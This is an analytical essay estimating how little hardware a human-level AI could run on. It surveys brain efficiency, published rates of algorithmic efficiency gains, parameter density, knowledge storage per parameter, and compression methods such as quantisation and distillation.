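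Chips could eventually become several hundred times more efficient than the brain, leaving aside the energy for fetching data, if one 4-bit FLOP can do the work of one synaptic operation. The CMOS model of Ho and colleagues puts the limit for 4-bit arithmetic at 4.7e15 FLOP/J, while the brain performs 1e13 synaptic operations per joule. NVIDIA's figure for a Rubin data centre in training, 1.4e13 FLOP/J at 4 bits, is already slightly above the brain's. If replacing each synaptic operation takes 100 dense FLOP, as Cannell's later estimate implies, both chip figures are effectively 100 times lower relative to the brain's.

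Byrnes answers that energy hardly matters. A chip that used a thousand times as much power as the brain would cost about $2 an hour to run at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than the minimum wage where he lives. A commenter under *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* adds that nothing stops people from building an artificial brain the size of a factory.

This reply seems sufficient for a data centre, but not for a phone or a home computer, since 20 kilowatts is more than most household circuits can supply. The energy argument also concerns only the operations that the brain performs. An AI that can do the same thinking with fewer operations can use less energy than the brain, even on hardware that is no more efficient per operation. In *Brain Efficiency*, the longer essay behind these claims, Cannell leaves that possibility aside and does not directly address how well the brain's learned algorithms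 suit their tasks.

### Where a gaming PC could fall short

Byrnes has listed the ways he could be wrong by a factor of a thousand or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with scale, and that nobody will discover the principle even a few years later. He also worries that he is confused about memory and that an AI will need 10 to 100 terabytes. He is less worried that an AI's design will include a lot of useless machinery, because he expects someone to notice and remove it within about three years.

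The first worry is about how fast AI software improves, which studying the number of synapses in the brain can't settle. The brain shows only that a good enough design exists. The second worry makes 75% look too confident for a single gaming card. The card is plausibly fast enough, since its computing speed is within a factor of about ten of what Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. But Byrnes's own corrected limit for memory is four times what the card holds, and Cannell's estimate of the brain's capacity, 10 terabytes, is 400 times what it holds.

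Even if Cannell is right on every count, the machine would be small by AI industry standards. Thirty-five of NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra chips could hold 10 terabytes, and about a dozen could read 1e14 bytes a second from memory. Twenty-five Rubin chips could supply 1e17 FLOP/s at 16 bits, and NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site has 40,000 Rubin chips.

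## How fast does the computing needed for a given ability fall?

Byrnes's estimate for a gaming PC assumes about three years of refinement after people learn how to build a human-level AI. How much those years would reduce the computing needed depends on how quickly AI software improves. Nobody can measure that rate for a system that doesn't exist yet, but researchers have measured it for abilities that AI systems already have.

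Researchers usually pick a level of ability, such as a score on a test, and find the model that first reached it. Other developers later reach the same score with less training computation. If they need only a third as much after a year, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. The term is slightly misleading, because gains from better training data count too. Better chips don't count, since computation is measured in FLOP rather than dollars or joules.

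*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an early estimate that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition program from 2012, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, the standard figure came from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, which found that the computation needed fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. This covered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

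### Newer estimates of training efficiency

A single test can't track progress for long, because models soon score close to 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test follows

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. On this scale, GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 2.65.

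They then related ability to training computation, F:

C = k ln F + b.

Here k measures how much ability rises with extra computation, and b measures the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for the same ability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168, so the computation needed fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

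Most of the uncertainty comes from k. Estimating k requires models of different sizes trained with the same recipe, and the data covered only three such families, all made by Meta, with four models in each.

| Model family | k | Yearly fall in computation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

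Because k is in the exponent, small differences in it change the yearly factor a lot. For a given Δb, halving k squares the factor. Ho and his co-authors are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it, so their range runs from 1 to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of MIRI, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, uses a more direct method. Scher took the Artificial Analysis index, an average of ten tests, and set thresholds at 5 points, 10 points and so on. For each threshold, he drew a line through the models that reached it with less training computation than any earlier model. On the median line, the computation needed falls 16-fold a year. An average that gives more weight to the thresholds with better data shows a 57-fold fall, which he rounds to 60.

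The individual lines range from a twofold fall per year at 50 points to a 30,000-fold fall per year at 45. The 45-point line starts with xAI's Grok 3, which took a great deal of computation to train. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same threshold with far less computation. Scher points out that algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week.

His results look more consistent across the three lines that cover more than two years, which fall 16-fold, 11-fold and 9-fold a year. Even these may be slightly too steep, because all three start with GPT-4. The data has no computation estimates for weaker models that may have passed the lowest thresholds earlier and with less computation. The 9-fold line is affected least, because its threshold of 20 points is just below GPT-4's score. It suggests that the computation needed to match GPT-4 fell roughly tenfold a year between 2023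 and 2025, rather than 60-fold.

In the comments on Scher's article, Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the 2025 paper with Ho, objected that the results depended on two wastefully trained models, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. When Scher removed both, the weighted average was 44-fold and the median was still 16-fold. Shah withdrew that objection but maintained that developers increasingly tune models to do well on tests and that test questions leak into training data. He also objected that recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which saves training computation but increases the computation needed to run them.

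Even so, Shah agreed that threefold a year was too low. The two disagreed much more about the method than about their forecasts for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025 after about 3.8e24 FLOP of training. Scher expected someone to match it a year later with 1.9e23 FLOP, a 20-fold saving, and Shah expected 3e23, a 13-fold saving.

### Why the estimates differ

Scher measures catch-up, or how little computing developers need to reach an ability that someone has already reached. The main estimate by Ho, Denain and colleagues concerns the frontier, meaning abilities that nobody has reached before. Catching up is easier partly because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation). Scher includes distilled models, while Ho's group leaves out those it can identify. When the group tried a method much like Scher's, it got a median of about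 tenfold a year, with results ranging from twofold to 400-fold.

The 2024 study's lower figure leaves out post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. The study also assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could change the result a lot, perhaps making the growth rate nine times slower.

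Epoch AI's informal review of these estimates, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a guess that the computing needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI could keep speeding up its own development without extra chips. In his simulations, learning the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45% of the uncertainty, more than learning all the other inputs combined.

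The differences grow quickly when the rates continue for the three years that Byrnes allows.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in training computation | Fall over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 study, pre-training only | 3-fold | 27-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 216-fold |
| Epoch AI's guess | 10-fold | 1,000-fold |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 4,100-fold |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 216,000-fold |

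Cannell estimates that training GPT-4 took about 1e25 FLOP, which would take one RTX 5090 about 3,000 years at its full 16-bit speed. Cutting the computing needed by a factor of 1,000 would reduce that to three years, and cutting it by a factor of 216,000 would reduce it to five days.

Catch-up is the more useful measure for judging where general-purpose AI could run, because it holds ability fixed. But these measurements all concern training, and a model that took little computation to train may still be too large for a phone.

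### Gains that appear only at large scale

If efficiency improved tenfold a year, training would have become almost a million times more efficient in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024. As Epoch AI points out, the two models' algorithms don't look different enough to explain that. It offers two other explanations, which could both be true: some improvements may save more computation in larger training runs, and training data has become much better.

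Gundlach and colleagues tested the first explanation by training small language models with and without certain improvements. Most of the improvements cut computation by less than half. Multiplied together, the separate savings would have cut it by a factor of 21.7, but using all the improvements at once cut it by a factor of 7.9 because their effects overlapped.

They then compared transformers, the 2017 design used in today's language models, with LSTMs, which many earlier models used and which read text one word at a time. They measured each new method by the factor by which it reduces the computation needed to match the old method's result. For most of the improvements they tested, this factor hardly changed with the amount of computation the old method used. For the switch from LSTMs to transformers, it rose from 6.3 when the LSTM used 1e15 FLOP to 26 when it used 3e16 FLOP, according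 to Epoch AI's account.

Gundlach and colleagues extend this trend to the amount of computation that notable models typically used in 2023, and estimate a total 3,360-fold reduction in the computing needed compared with an LSTM. The move to transformers and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from together account for 88% of this reduction on a logarithmic scale.

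This is a very long extrapolation, since the LSTM experiments used less than a millionth of the 1e23 FLOP at which Epoch AI discusses the result. At that scale, Epoch AI gives the total as over 20,000-fold, six times the paper's figure. Another Epoch AI article, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, puts the transformer's gain at large scale at only 10- to 50-fold.

If the result is broadly right, some of the older estimates treat growth in computing as if it were a steady stream of inventions. Suppose a new design cuts the computation needed by a factor of ten in a small training run and by a factor of a thousand in a huge one. If developers use more computation every year, the measured saving will rise every year even if nobody invents anything else. But the design lowers the computation needed for a fixed level of ability only once.

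Scale is a less convincing explanation for Scher's catch-up lines, because each line compares real models at about the same level of ability, and nearly all of them are transformers. Better data is a more likely cause.

### Small models that learn from large ones

Some of the better data comes from larger models, which complicates the data explanation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's ability with 40% fewer parameters. Its training took only 3% as much computation as BERT's, but that figure leaves out the computation used to train BERT.

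Published figures for training computation usually leave this out. A model trained with little computation by copying a more computation-intensive one therefore doesn't show that anyone could have reached the same ability from scratch with so little. Developers who can't use a more capable model's outputs, including those at the frontier, who have no such model to copy, would probably see slower progress than Scher's lines suggest.

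This objection doesn't apply to running the model. Once someone has trained the large model, the small one runs without it. Distillation also can't explain all the progress, since Ho's group still found rapid progress after trying to exclude distilled models, although developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation.

### Ability per parameter

Whether a model fits on a device depends mainly on how many parameters it has. Developers can reach a given ability with a smaller model by training it on more text than would be efficient. Training then takes more computing, but the finished model takes less to run. Model size therefore has to be measured separately from training computing.

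The best-known one comes from Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They define a model's density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters,

where the effective parameters are the number that a standard reference model would need for the same test scores. A model with 2 billion parameters that does as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

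To find the effective number, they trained six small models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, on different amounts of text. They measured each model's loss, which shows how poorly it predicts the right answers to test questions, and fitted the formula

loss = aN^(−α) + bD^(−β),

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Such small models mostly guess on hard tests, so the researchers used larger published models to work out how loss translates into test scores. They could then work backwards from any model's scores to the size of the reference model that would match it, assuming training on a trillion tokens.

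Across 29 open-weight models and five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the highest density grew by about 0.7% a day, so it doubled every ln 2/0.007 = 99 days, or 3.3 months. For example, the team's MiniCPM model, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched the 7-billion-parameter Mistral 7B about four months after Mistral released it. A later version, published in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*, covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* from Tsinghua University. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score would fall almost 11-fold a year.

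This rate may be too high, because the reference models always train on a trillion tokens while many recent models have trained on far more. Some of the apparent gain in density may therefore come from extra training rather than a better method.

The formula itself also inflates the density of very good models. With a trillion tokens, even an infinitely large reference model would still have a loss of bD^(−β). As a real model's loss approaches that floor, its effective size tends to infinity. And the largest reference model has only 800 million parameters, so the effective size of any strong model is an extrapolation. (Several of the researchers also work for ModelBest, an AI company, and the team develops compact models itself.)

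The number of parameters needed has not fallen for every ability, either. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked models 1,400 factual questions, many of them about obscure people and places. Models can't work out such facts by reasoning, so they have to store them. If factual knowledge had followed the densing law, accuracy at a given model size would have risen by 1.29 percentage points a month. Across 100 open-weight models, it rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

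This is evidence that newer models don't recall more obscure facts than older ones of the same size. It is weaker evidence against the densing law, which Li says it refutes, because the tests behind that law mostly measure reasoning, programming and more common knowledge. Small models could improve at those without learning more obscure facts. If so, a small general-purpose system would be more likely to fall short on knowledge than on reasoning, unless it could look things up.

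### How far a gaming card lags behind

Another way to measure progress is to fix the hardware and see how long the models it can run take to catch up with the best models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on one top gaming card, such as the RTX 5090, could match the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. An earlier estimate for open-weight models of any size had put the gap at 5 to 22 months, so the limit on size didn't seem to add much delay.

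For example, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters from July 2025 scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point more than OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up about 15 GB, less than half the card's memory.

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. For example, Microsoft's Phi 4, which has 15 billion parameters, scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, in December 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 54% six months earlier. But on LMArena, a website where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models, Phi 4's rating was 82 points lower than Claude's, which means that people would prefer Claude's answer about 62% of the time. Phi 4 also rated slightly below the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so it was more than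 18 months behind the frontier on LMArena, compared with six months on GPQA Diamond.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large gap in ability. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the frontier gains about 0.55 points a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If the best model that runs on a gaming card is a year behind the frontier, it trails by about that much.

More recent results for laptops suggest that small models have kept improving. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, the best score on the Artificial Analysis index from a model that runs on a MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 in 24 months. The article describes this as a doubling every 10.7 months and compares it with Moore's law. That comparison doesn't mean much, because Moore's law counts transistors, whereas a model that scores 40 on the index isn't twice as capable as one that scores 20.

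The article's figures for individual models are more informative. Google's Gemma 4 26B scores 31 and takes up 14 GB, while the Chinese model GLM-4.6 scores 33 and takes up about 110 GB, even after heavy compression. Gemma would fit easily on an RTX 5090, but GLM-4.6 would need more than three times the card's memory.

### What prices show

Prices are a partly independent check, because they reflect what it costs to run a model for real customers. A million tokens from a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 at the end of 2022. By August 2024 the price had fallen to 7.5 cents, according to Tsinghua University. That is a fall of nearly 30-fold a year. Scher finds similar falls at other levels of ability, with a median of 37-fold a year.

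But price per token is misleading when newer models use more tokens, and reasoning models often use many more. Scher compares two Qwen models released seven and a half months apart. The older model, Qwen2.5-72B, uses all its 72 billion parameters for every token. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion, and it did better on the tests even though its training took about a tenth as much computation.

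| | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights at 4 bits | 36 GB | 15 GB |
| Arithmetic per token | 1.4e11 FLOP | 6e9 FLOP |
| Fits on an RTX 5090 | no | yes |

The newer model is much easier to run if we count only its weights and its arithmetic per token. But Scher found that it cost more to use, because its price per token was about the same and it wrote many more tokens for each answer. Prices also include profit margins, so they don't show exactly how much computation each model used.

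Another 2025 study led by Gundlach accounted for the number of tokens models used. Scher reports that it found the price of a given test performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, much more slowly than the price per token. Some of that fall came from cheaper hardware and stronger competition. To estimate the gain from better algorithms, the study looked only at open-weight models, to reduce the effect of competition, and subtracted the fall in hardware prices. It put the gain at about threefold a year.

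Threefold a year is probably the safest of these rates for running a model, because it is measured over whole tasks rather than per token or per parameter. It still relies on test scores, so it could be too high if models were tuned to the tests. Even so, it is far faster than the improvement in chips, which took more than four years to become three times as efficient when GPU efficiency was doubling every 2.7 years. Over Byrnes's three years of refinement, software improving at this rate would cut the computing needed to run a system 27-fold, while chips improving at that older pace would roughly double the computing available per joule.

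## How small could a general-purpose system become?

If the computing needed for a fixed ability kept falling threefold a year, a one-parameter model would match today's 30-billion-parameter models in about 22 years. One parameter can't do anything of interest, so the trend has to stop before then.

The easiest part of the limit to calculate comes from knowledge, because a model has to store any fact it can't work out. Li gives the example of an institution's founding year. If the year is known only to fall within a certain 500-year span, specifying it takes about 9 bits (log₂ 500), and a cleverer design can't reduce that.

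### How many bits a parameter can hold

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (a different Li; 2024) invented up to 20 million people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They picked the details at random, so they knew that each biography contained about 47 bits of information, excluding the name. They wrote the biographies in English, trained small language models on nothing else, and worked out from their accuracy how many bits the models must have stored.

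The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and this hardly changed with their size or shape. They could also answer questions about the people described in their training data, so they had done more than memorise sentences. But reaching 2 bits took about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training. With 100 exposures, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure by training models on random strings of tokens. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. For a string x, the amount memorised is

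information in x − (−log₂ p(x)),

where p(x) is the probability that the trained model gives the string. For example, 64 tokens picked at random from a list of 2,048 contain 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If the model gives that string a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it has stored 604 of them. Morris and colleagues kept adding strings until the total stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra space went to waste.

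The two figures measure different things. Morris and colleagues count anything that makes a string easier to reproduce, while Allen-Zhu and Li count facts that a model has picked out of ordinary sentences. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for models that had to memorise random labels. The figure of 2 bits per parameter seems the most relevant for estimating usable knowledge.

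| Condition | Bits per parameter | Stored by 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 3.6 | 13.5 GB |
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 7.5 GB |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 3.8 GB |

All of this is extrapolation, because the largest model in Morris and colleagues' table of capacities has 6.9 million parameters, about 4,000 times fewer than 30 billion.

### What a 30-billion-parameter model leaves out

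Allen-Zhu and Li roughly estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At 2 bits per parameter, a 30-billion-parameter model could store four times that amount.

Real models do much worse, partly because of what they train on. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored one-twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. At that rate, a 30-billion-parameter model would hold about 0.2 GB of useful knowledge. Putting a marker such as a website's name in front of the useful text raised the amount stored to half of what it was without junk, because the models learned which source had the useful text.

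In Li's tests of published models, each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points to the share of questions answered correctly, so a 30-billion-parameter model should score about 24 points below one with a trillion. The facts it lacks are mostly obscure. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters can't reliably name both the field and one real piece of work of a computer scientist whose papers have 10 to 50 citations. Li also cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take about a trillion parameters.

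A person doesn't know all of Wikidata either. Byrnes's upper limit for what a brain stores is 100 GB, which would take 400 billion parameters at 2 bits each. His original figure of 10 GB would take 40 billion.

Much of the factual knowledge a model uses could be stored outside it. The 4.5 billion words of English Wikipedia take up about 27 GB as plain text, which fits in a phone's storage, and a search program can find the right page without a neural network. The model then has to process the page, which takes time and enlarges its KV cache. It also needs some information about the subject in its weights to detect when it needs the page.

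### Quantisation, distillation and mixture-of-experts

To quantise a block of parameters, a program sets a scale factor based on the largest one, divides each parameter by that factor, and rounds the result to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a block contains 0.90, −0.47 and 0.11. The largest magnitude in NVIDIA's 4-bit format is 6, so the scale factor is 0.90 / 6 = 0.15, and the three parameters are stored as 6, −3 and 0.5. Multiplying these by the scale factor gives 0.90, −0.45 and 0.075, so the largest parameter is unchanged but the smallest has shrunk by about a third.

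Besides memory and bandwidth, this can save arithmetic, but only if the chip has circuits for the shorter numbers.

Allen-Zhu and Li's models lost no knowledge when their parameters were reduced from 16 bits to 8, even when they were storing as much as they could. Reducing the parameters to 4 bits cut the models' capacity from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7, so a gigabyte of 8-bit parameters held more knowledge than a gigabyte of 4-bit ones. At those rates, a 15 GB file would store 3.8 GB of knowledge with 15 billion 8-bit parameters and 2.6 GB with 30 billion 4-bit parameters.

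This seems to conflict with NVIDIA's claim that its Nemotron model lost almost no accuracy at 4 bits. But Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one method of quantisation, and NVIDIA kept some layers at higher precision. Nemotron may also have held less knowledge than it had capacity for, or may have lost obscure facts that NVIDIA's tests don't cover. Whatever the explanation, a file with fewer than 2 bits per parameter can't contain 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. The "1-bit" version of Mistral Large 4 has about 1.8 bits per parameter, so it would have to lose some knowledge if the original held the full 2.

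Distillation replaces the model with a smaller one. The large model, or teacher, reads a text and gives a probability for every possible next token. The small model, or student, does the same, and training adjusts it to reduce

−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ,

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, explains why this works better than training on the text alone. If the next word in the text is "five", ordinary training penalises a model as much for expecting "5" as for expecting "sausage". The teacher gives "5" a fair chance, so the student learns that it was nearly right. (Developers who can't see a teacher's probabilities have to train on the text it writes, which contains less information.)

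A smaller model needs less memory, arithmetic and bandwidth. Goedecke compares GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, to a Gemma model 58 times smaller. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gets 25%, GPT-3 scored about 44% and the Gemma model scores about 65%. Better training data explains some of the improvement, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation.

Distillation gives the student model better training data without increasing how much the model can store. Developers probably distil nearly all small models already, so today's small models include most of the gain.

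In a mixture-of-experts model, a small part of the network called the router scores the experts for each token. The model runs the few highest-scoring experts and adds their outputs, weighted by score. With 32 experts, Allen-Zhu and Li's models used 8.8% of their parameters per token, yet ordinary models of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as much knowledge. Li's tests also indicate that total size matters more for knowledge than the number of active parameters, those used per token. Among 41 published mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in scores, compared with 41% for active parameters.

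| Method | Memory | Arithmetic per token | Bandwidth, one user | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits to 8 | halved | depends on the chip | halved | no knowledge lost |
| 16 bits to 4 | cut to a quarter | depends on the chip | cut to a quarter | capacity down from 2 to 0.7 bits per parameter |
| Distillation (DistilBERT) | down 40% | lower | down 40% | 3% of BERT's ability |
| 32 experts | unchanged | down about 90% | down about 90% | 1.3 times less knowledge |

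Mixture-of-experts therefore helps least of the three in fitting a model onto a gaming card, because the card runs out of memory before it runs out of computing power. Mixture-of-experts makes a model that already fits run faster.

The savings from distillation and quantisation don't simply multiply. Quantisation works because a model has spare capacity in its parameters, and a small distilled model trained on a lot of text probably has less of it.

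### Thinking for longer

A small model can partly make up for being small by writing out its reasoning before it answers. Each token it writes takes another pass through the network, and the model can use its earlier steps instead of doing everything in one pass.

Suppose a 3-billion-parameter model writes 10,000 tokens and a 30-billion-parameter model writes 1,000. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, each does 6e13 FLOP. At 4 bits per parameter, each also reads a total of 15 TB of weights from memory. The small model takes as much arithmetic and time as the large one, but its weights take up 1.5 GB instead of 15 GB.

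On some tasks, the gain from thinking is very large. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up numbers in a list and add them to a running total. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably do four steps in one go without writing out its working. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of the same model, managed over 100.

Thinking helps much less with facts. Li compared 30 models with and without thinking, and thinking raised their scores on his questions by an average of 2.3 points. The gain was largest for moderately obscure facts and disappeared for the rarest. This fits the idea that thinking helps a model retrieve facts it has stored but can't supply missing ones.

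Another option is to run the same layers several times for each token. In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models that pass each token through their layers four times. The versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most tests. Four passes through 2.6 billion parameters take about as much arithmetic as one pass through 10 billion, so this approach again saves only memory.

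Zhu and colleagues also found that the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whether or not they were looped. The looped models were better at combining facts, for example in questions that take several steps. So, at least in small models, the ability to use knowledge can improve without any increase in the ability to store it.

### A small core that looks things up

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wants to take this separation much further. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he predicted that a "cognitive core" of about a billion parameters could be very good at thinking, and that in 20 years people would have productive conversations with one. It would store little trivia, but it would detect when it lacked a fact and look it up.

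Karpathy thinks current models remember too much. A model can recite a string of random characters after seeing it only once or twice in training, which no person could do. He suggests that people look for general patterns because their memories are bad, and that all the material models have memorised hinders them from doing the same. He blames the training data for the models' size. He calls a typical page of it "total garbage" and says most of a large model's work goes into compressing such pages. He proposes using capable models to pick out the parts of the data that teach thinking, then distilling the result into a small model.

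The experiment with junk text supports him on one point, since the junk took up capacity that could have stored useful facts. It doesn't show that a model trained on better text would reason better.

The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why the core should need as many as a billion parameters, when a 20-billion-parameter model already beats the original GPT-4, which he said had over a trillion. Karpathy gave no calculation, but felt that a model should need at least a billion parameters to do anything interesting. He also felt that it needs some basic knowledge, because it can't think if it has to look everything up. At 2 bits per parameter, a billion parameters would hold 250 MB, about a seventh of Allen-Zhu and Li's upper estimate for Wikipedia and the textbooks. That seems like plenty for basic knowledge, if the training data is clean and other skills don't take up the space.

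Goedecke likes the idea but doubts that reasoning can be separated from facts. People learn a technique from particular examples and only later apply it more widely, so a model without the examples might lack the technique too. He also cites research by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, which found that larger models form broader concepts. A question about dogs activates only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a large one also has patterns for "animal" and "pet". Good reasoning may need these broader concepts, and a small model may not have room for them.

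### Chess and a home computer from 1995

Some people expect the limit to be far lower than Karpathy does. Christiano's chess example is the best evidence that a task can feel very hard and still need little computing. People once assumed chess drew on the whole of human intelligence. Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, guesses that a network with fewer than 50 million parameters can play chess at a superhuman level, whereas a honey bee has about a billion synapses. Christiano thinks that science makes better use of a brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better.

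Chess also suits small programs unusually well, because a chess program needs almost no facts and can make up for its small size by taking the time to search many positions before each move.

Yudkowsky's claims are more extreme. He has suggested that human-level intelligence could run on a home computer from 1995, and that a superintelligence could probably write a program that ran it on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes knows of no written justification for either claim.

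One objection to the 286 is that it is too slow to process video. A video of 640 by 480 pixels at 30 frames a second contains about 9 million pixels a second. Even three operations on each would take about 28 million operations a second, and the fastest versions of the chip ran at about 25 megahertz. A program could get round this by using a smaller picture and fewer frames. At 160 by 120 pixels and ten frames a second, it would have fewer than 200,000 pixels to process each second. The program would see poorly, but that wouldn't rule out general intelligence.

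The memory objection is harder to avoid. A 286 can address at most 16 MB, and Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated to handle with so little stored knowledge. A program can sometimes recompute what it hasn't stored, but a 286 is too slow to do much of that. Many home computers in 1995 had no more memory than this, though they also had hard disks of several hundred megabytes. Sixteen megabytes is 128 million bits, less than 1% of Allen-Zhu and Li's upper estimate for Wikipedia and the textbooks. A 1995 computer would therefore have to keep nearly all its knowledge on a slow disk, and its reasoning core would have to be about 30 times smaller than Karpathy's, even if his were stored at 4 bits per parameter. Nothing rules this out, but no existing system provides evidence that it's possible.

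### Where small models fall behind

Long tasks provide the best evidence that a model's size matters for more than knowledge. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ, which falls to one half after ln 0.5 / ln p steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps until success falls to 50% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

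A model that scores 99.9% on a short test can do tasks ten times as long as one that scores 99%, even though their scores are almost equal. A small model may therefore match a larger model's benchmark score but still be able to do much less work alone.

Sinha and colleagues tested this on Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, using the running total described above and giving the models one number to look up at a time. The task supplies all the facts and the plan, so a larger model gains nothing from knowing more. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but the larger models kept the total correct for many more steps. Even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps when it wasn't allowed to write out its working.

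The models also did worse than the formula predicts, because their accuracy fell over the course of the task. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier steps, the models made more mistakes of their own. Larger models were no better at resisting this, but thinking models were. Asking a small model several times and combining its answers didn't reproduce the benefit of a larger one.

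A small model could avoid this problem by writing a three-line program to do the addition. Many long tasks contain parts that ordinary software can do without error, so the test probably overstates the handicap of a small model with tools. The result is still a problem for Karpathy's proposal, because looking up facts wouldn't have helped with the addition.

More realistic tests also show steep declines, but they are harder to interpret. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) reports tests of GPT-5-mini (a smaller version of GPT-5) and Claude 4 Sonnet on embodied tasks, which involve acting in a physical environment. As the tasks got longer, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% to 7% and Claude's from 96% to 4%. Neither model's size is public, and their success rates fell by similar amounts, so the results don't show that a smaller model declines more.

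It may not even show a special weakness at long tasks. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) argues that a lower success rate on a longer task isn't enough to establish this weakness, and proposes comparing that rate with the rate predicted from the model's success on the separate parts. If GPT-5-mini's longest tasks were equivalent to 34 of its short ones in a row, a constant failure rate would explain the whole decline.

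General-purpose AI must also learn unfamiliar tasks, which none of these tests measures. Byrnes thinks people most clearly outperform current AI at this, and that the amount of knowledge they have stored isn't the reason. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that a fairly simple core of intelligence remains to be discovered. If he's right, we can't infer how small that core could be from the weaknesses of small language models.

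A system that learns while in use also needs memory to store what it learns. A common method is to add a small set of new parameters, called an adapter, to a trained model and train only the adapter. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026), adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter model stored at least 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, an adapter with 10 million parameters could hold 2.5 MB, enough for the details of about 400,000 of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. However, these adapters memorised random tokens, and learning a new skill may take far more parameters than memorising a list.

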